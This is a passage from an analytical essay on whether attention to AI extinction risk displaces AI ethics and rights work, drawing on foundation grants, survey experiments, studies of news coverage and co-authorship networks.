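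The timing in the United States also counts against displacement. American foundations put more money into work against biased AI after the racial-justice protests of 2020. By the first half of 2023, when public debate about extinction had only just taken off, an interviewee at the MacArthur Foundation thought this trend was already receding. That summer the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. Grants take months to prepare, so the increase does not rule out a slower effect, but the promise by ten foundations that November is also evidence against displacement.

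Publicity about extinction risk may even have helped rights groups. Foundation staff told the European AI & Society Fund that the "media frenzy" after ChatGPT's release made it easier to persuade colleagues that AI mattered to their field. The coverage included talk of extinction as well as stories about schools, jobs and journalism. The number of organisations the Fund supported then doubled in two years. The interviews do not show which stories persuaded anyone, so talk of extinction may have played no part.

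Displacement is more likely within governments, because an agency has a fixed staff and budget. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy paid $5 million, so a private donor helped shape a public research programme. But the programme's $10 million a year was only about 1 percent of the foundation's computer-science budget. The British government's decision to end its AI Security Institute's work on bias is a stronger example of displacement, though there is no evidence that a nonprofit asked for it.

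AlgorithmWatch gives one example of money buying access to legislators. In 2022 Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed Max Katz in the office of the American senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Müller and Spielkamp call this a direct channel of influence, but they do not show what Katz advised or what Heinrich changed as a result. It is reasonable to worry about private donors paying for staff in a legislator's office, but the placement did not keep rights advocates out, since the Senate's first forum on AI included unions and civil-liberties groups.

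The Fund also raised a concern about FLI's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. FLI presents itself as civil society and attends many of the same policy meetings as the Fund's grantees. The Fund warned that many policymakers would take FLI's well-publicised position for the "civil society view". An official who has met FLI might then feel no need to hear from a group representing migrants or welfare claimants, even if no money had moved and no application had been rejected. The Fund named no official who had done this. FLI also promoted several rights demands during the AI Act negotiations, which would have reduced the effect.

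### Experiments on public concern

People have limited attention, so warnings about extinction could lower concern about discrimination even if budgets stay the same. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

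The experiment had four groups. One saw five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another saw headlines and texts about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw ones about AI's benefits. The control group saw none. The material came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

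As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They mostly did not lower ratings of immediate harms, contrary to the displacement claim.

| Rating of immediate harms after extinction headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
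| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they occur, 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The numbers in brackets are adjusted P values. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values upwards because they tested many hypotheses, which makes some chance findings likely. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

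Only one result supports displacement. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Because the third study had no British participants and asked people to rate more statements, a small effect in some settings remains possible. The title's "do not distract" is slightly stronger than the data support, but a large or general effect looks unlikely.

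People in all groups also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Concern rose when messages dealt with lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health, whereas extinction messages had not produced lasting public mobilisation. Several of the researchers work for advocacy organisations and wanted to find effective messages. If they are right, catastrophic-risk campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms, which would make them less likely to compete with rights groups for public sympathy.

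Hoes and Gilardi surveyed people shortly after a single exposure, which is a weak substitute for months of news. Rating scales also let people give everything a high score, but a legislator with one afternoon left before a vote, or a chair deciding which risks go on a compulsory list, has to choose. The experiments cannot show who gets invited to a drafting group or which paragraphs stay in the text.

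In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, using the study to declare the distraction claim simply untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, interprets the result better, treating it as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaving open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

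### News coverage

Journalists could still write so much about extinction that readers miss stories about rights. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined the negative effects of AI reported by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used a language model to select articles on the effects of AI and summarise each harm, which gave them 47,731 reported harms from 16,312 articles.

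They sorted the harms into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. The period studied included the open letter calling for a pause, the Bletchley summit and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Talk of catastrophe may have displaced some news coverage of rights, but not enough to put existential risks ahead of legal and rights-related ones.

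The order describes nearly three years combined, so it could hide a few months in 2023 when extinction dominated. The sample is also narrow for a question about Brussels. It contains only articles in English, so most of the newspapers that German or French legislators read are absent. The researchers could also retrieve just 26 percent of the articles they had selected, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages.

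A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), compared news with academic research and found that journalists gave more weight to tangible social harms than researchers did. Misinformation, for example, ranked seventh in a large collection of papers on AI risk but was more prominent in the news. Misuse by malicious people ranked second in the news and third in the papers. Misuse can mean anything from fraud to weapons, so it does not belong neatly to either group of nonprofits.

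Governments may follow a different agenda from newspapers. In 2023, an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, notes that the subject had recently reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. A prime minister who hears about extinction from his advisers can put it at the top of a summit agenda even while most newspapers write about jobs. The Bletchley summit fits this description, so the news studies are weaker evidence about summits than about public debate.

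### Competition between researchers

Drafting groups need experts, so competition for them could matter as much as competition for money. Roytburg and Miller mapped conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. Over the six years as a whole, neither field was much smaller than the other.

In the co-authorship network, a chain of up to five co-authorships could connect 16.9 percent of the pairs of safety and ethics researchers. Randomly assigning the labels "safety" and "ethics" in the same network raised the figure to 21.5 percent. The two fields are therefore separated, but only moderately.

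They also argue that the connections between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers, compared with 52.9 percent when researchers were labeled at random. Academic networks generally depend on a few prolific people, and this one depended on them only slightly more for links between the two fields.

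The distance between AI safety and AI ethics can be used to argue either that safety funding draws people away from ethics or that it doesn't. If safety researchers mostly come from different departments and would never have worked on discrimination, the funding takes few people from ethics. But a doctoral student who could have joined either field spends several years in one of them, and well-funded fellowships could influence that choice. Coauthorship data cannot show what those students would otherwise have studied.

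Many of the people involved still believe they are competing. Campos and Schiff write that contests over attention and funding, and a lack of mutual support, have created resentment. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and warned about AI's dangers, some ethics researchers asked why he had not spoken up when Google pushed out Timnit Gebru after a dispute over a paper on language models. Campos and Schiff also point out that AI ethics has been unusually successful in getting governments' attention, since most official AI strategies contain long sections on it. They criticize the catastrophic-risk side for forming close ties with AI companies while largely failing to build coalitions with ethics groups, which they consider its more natural allies.
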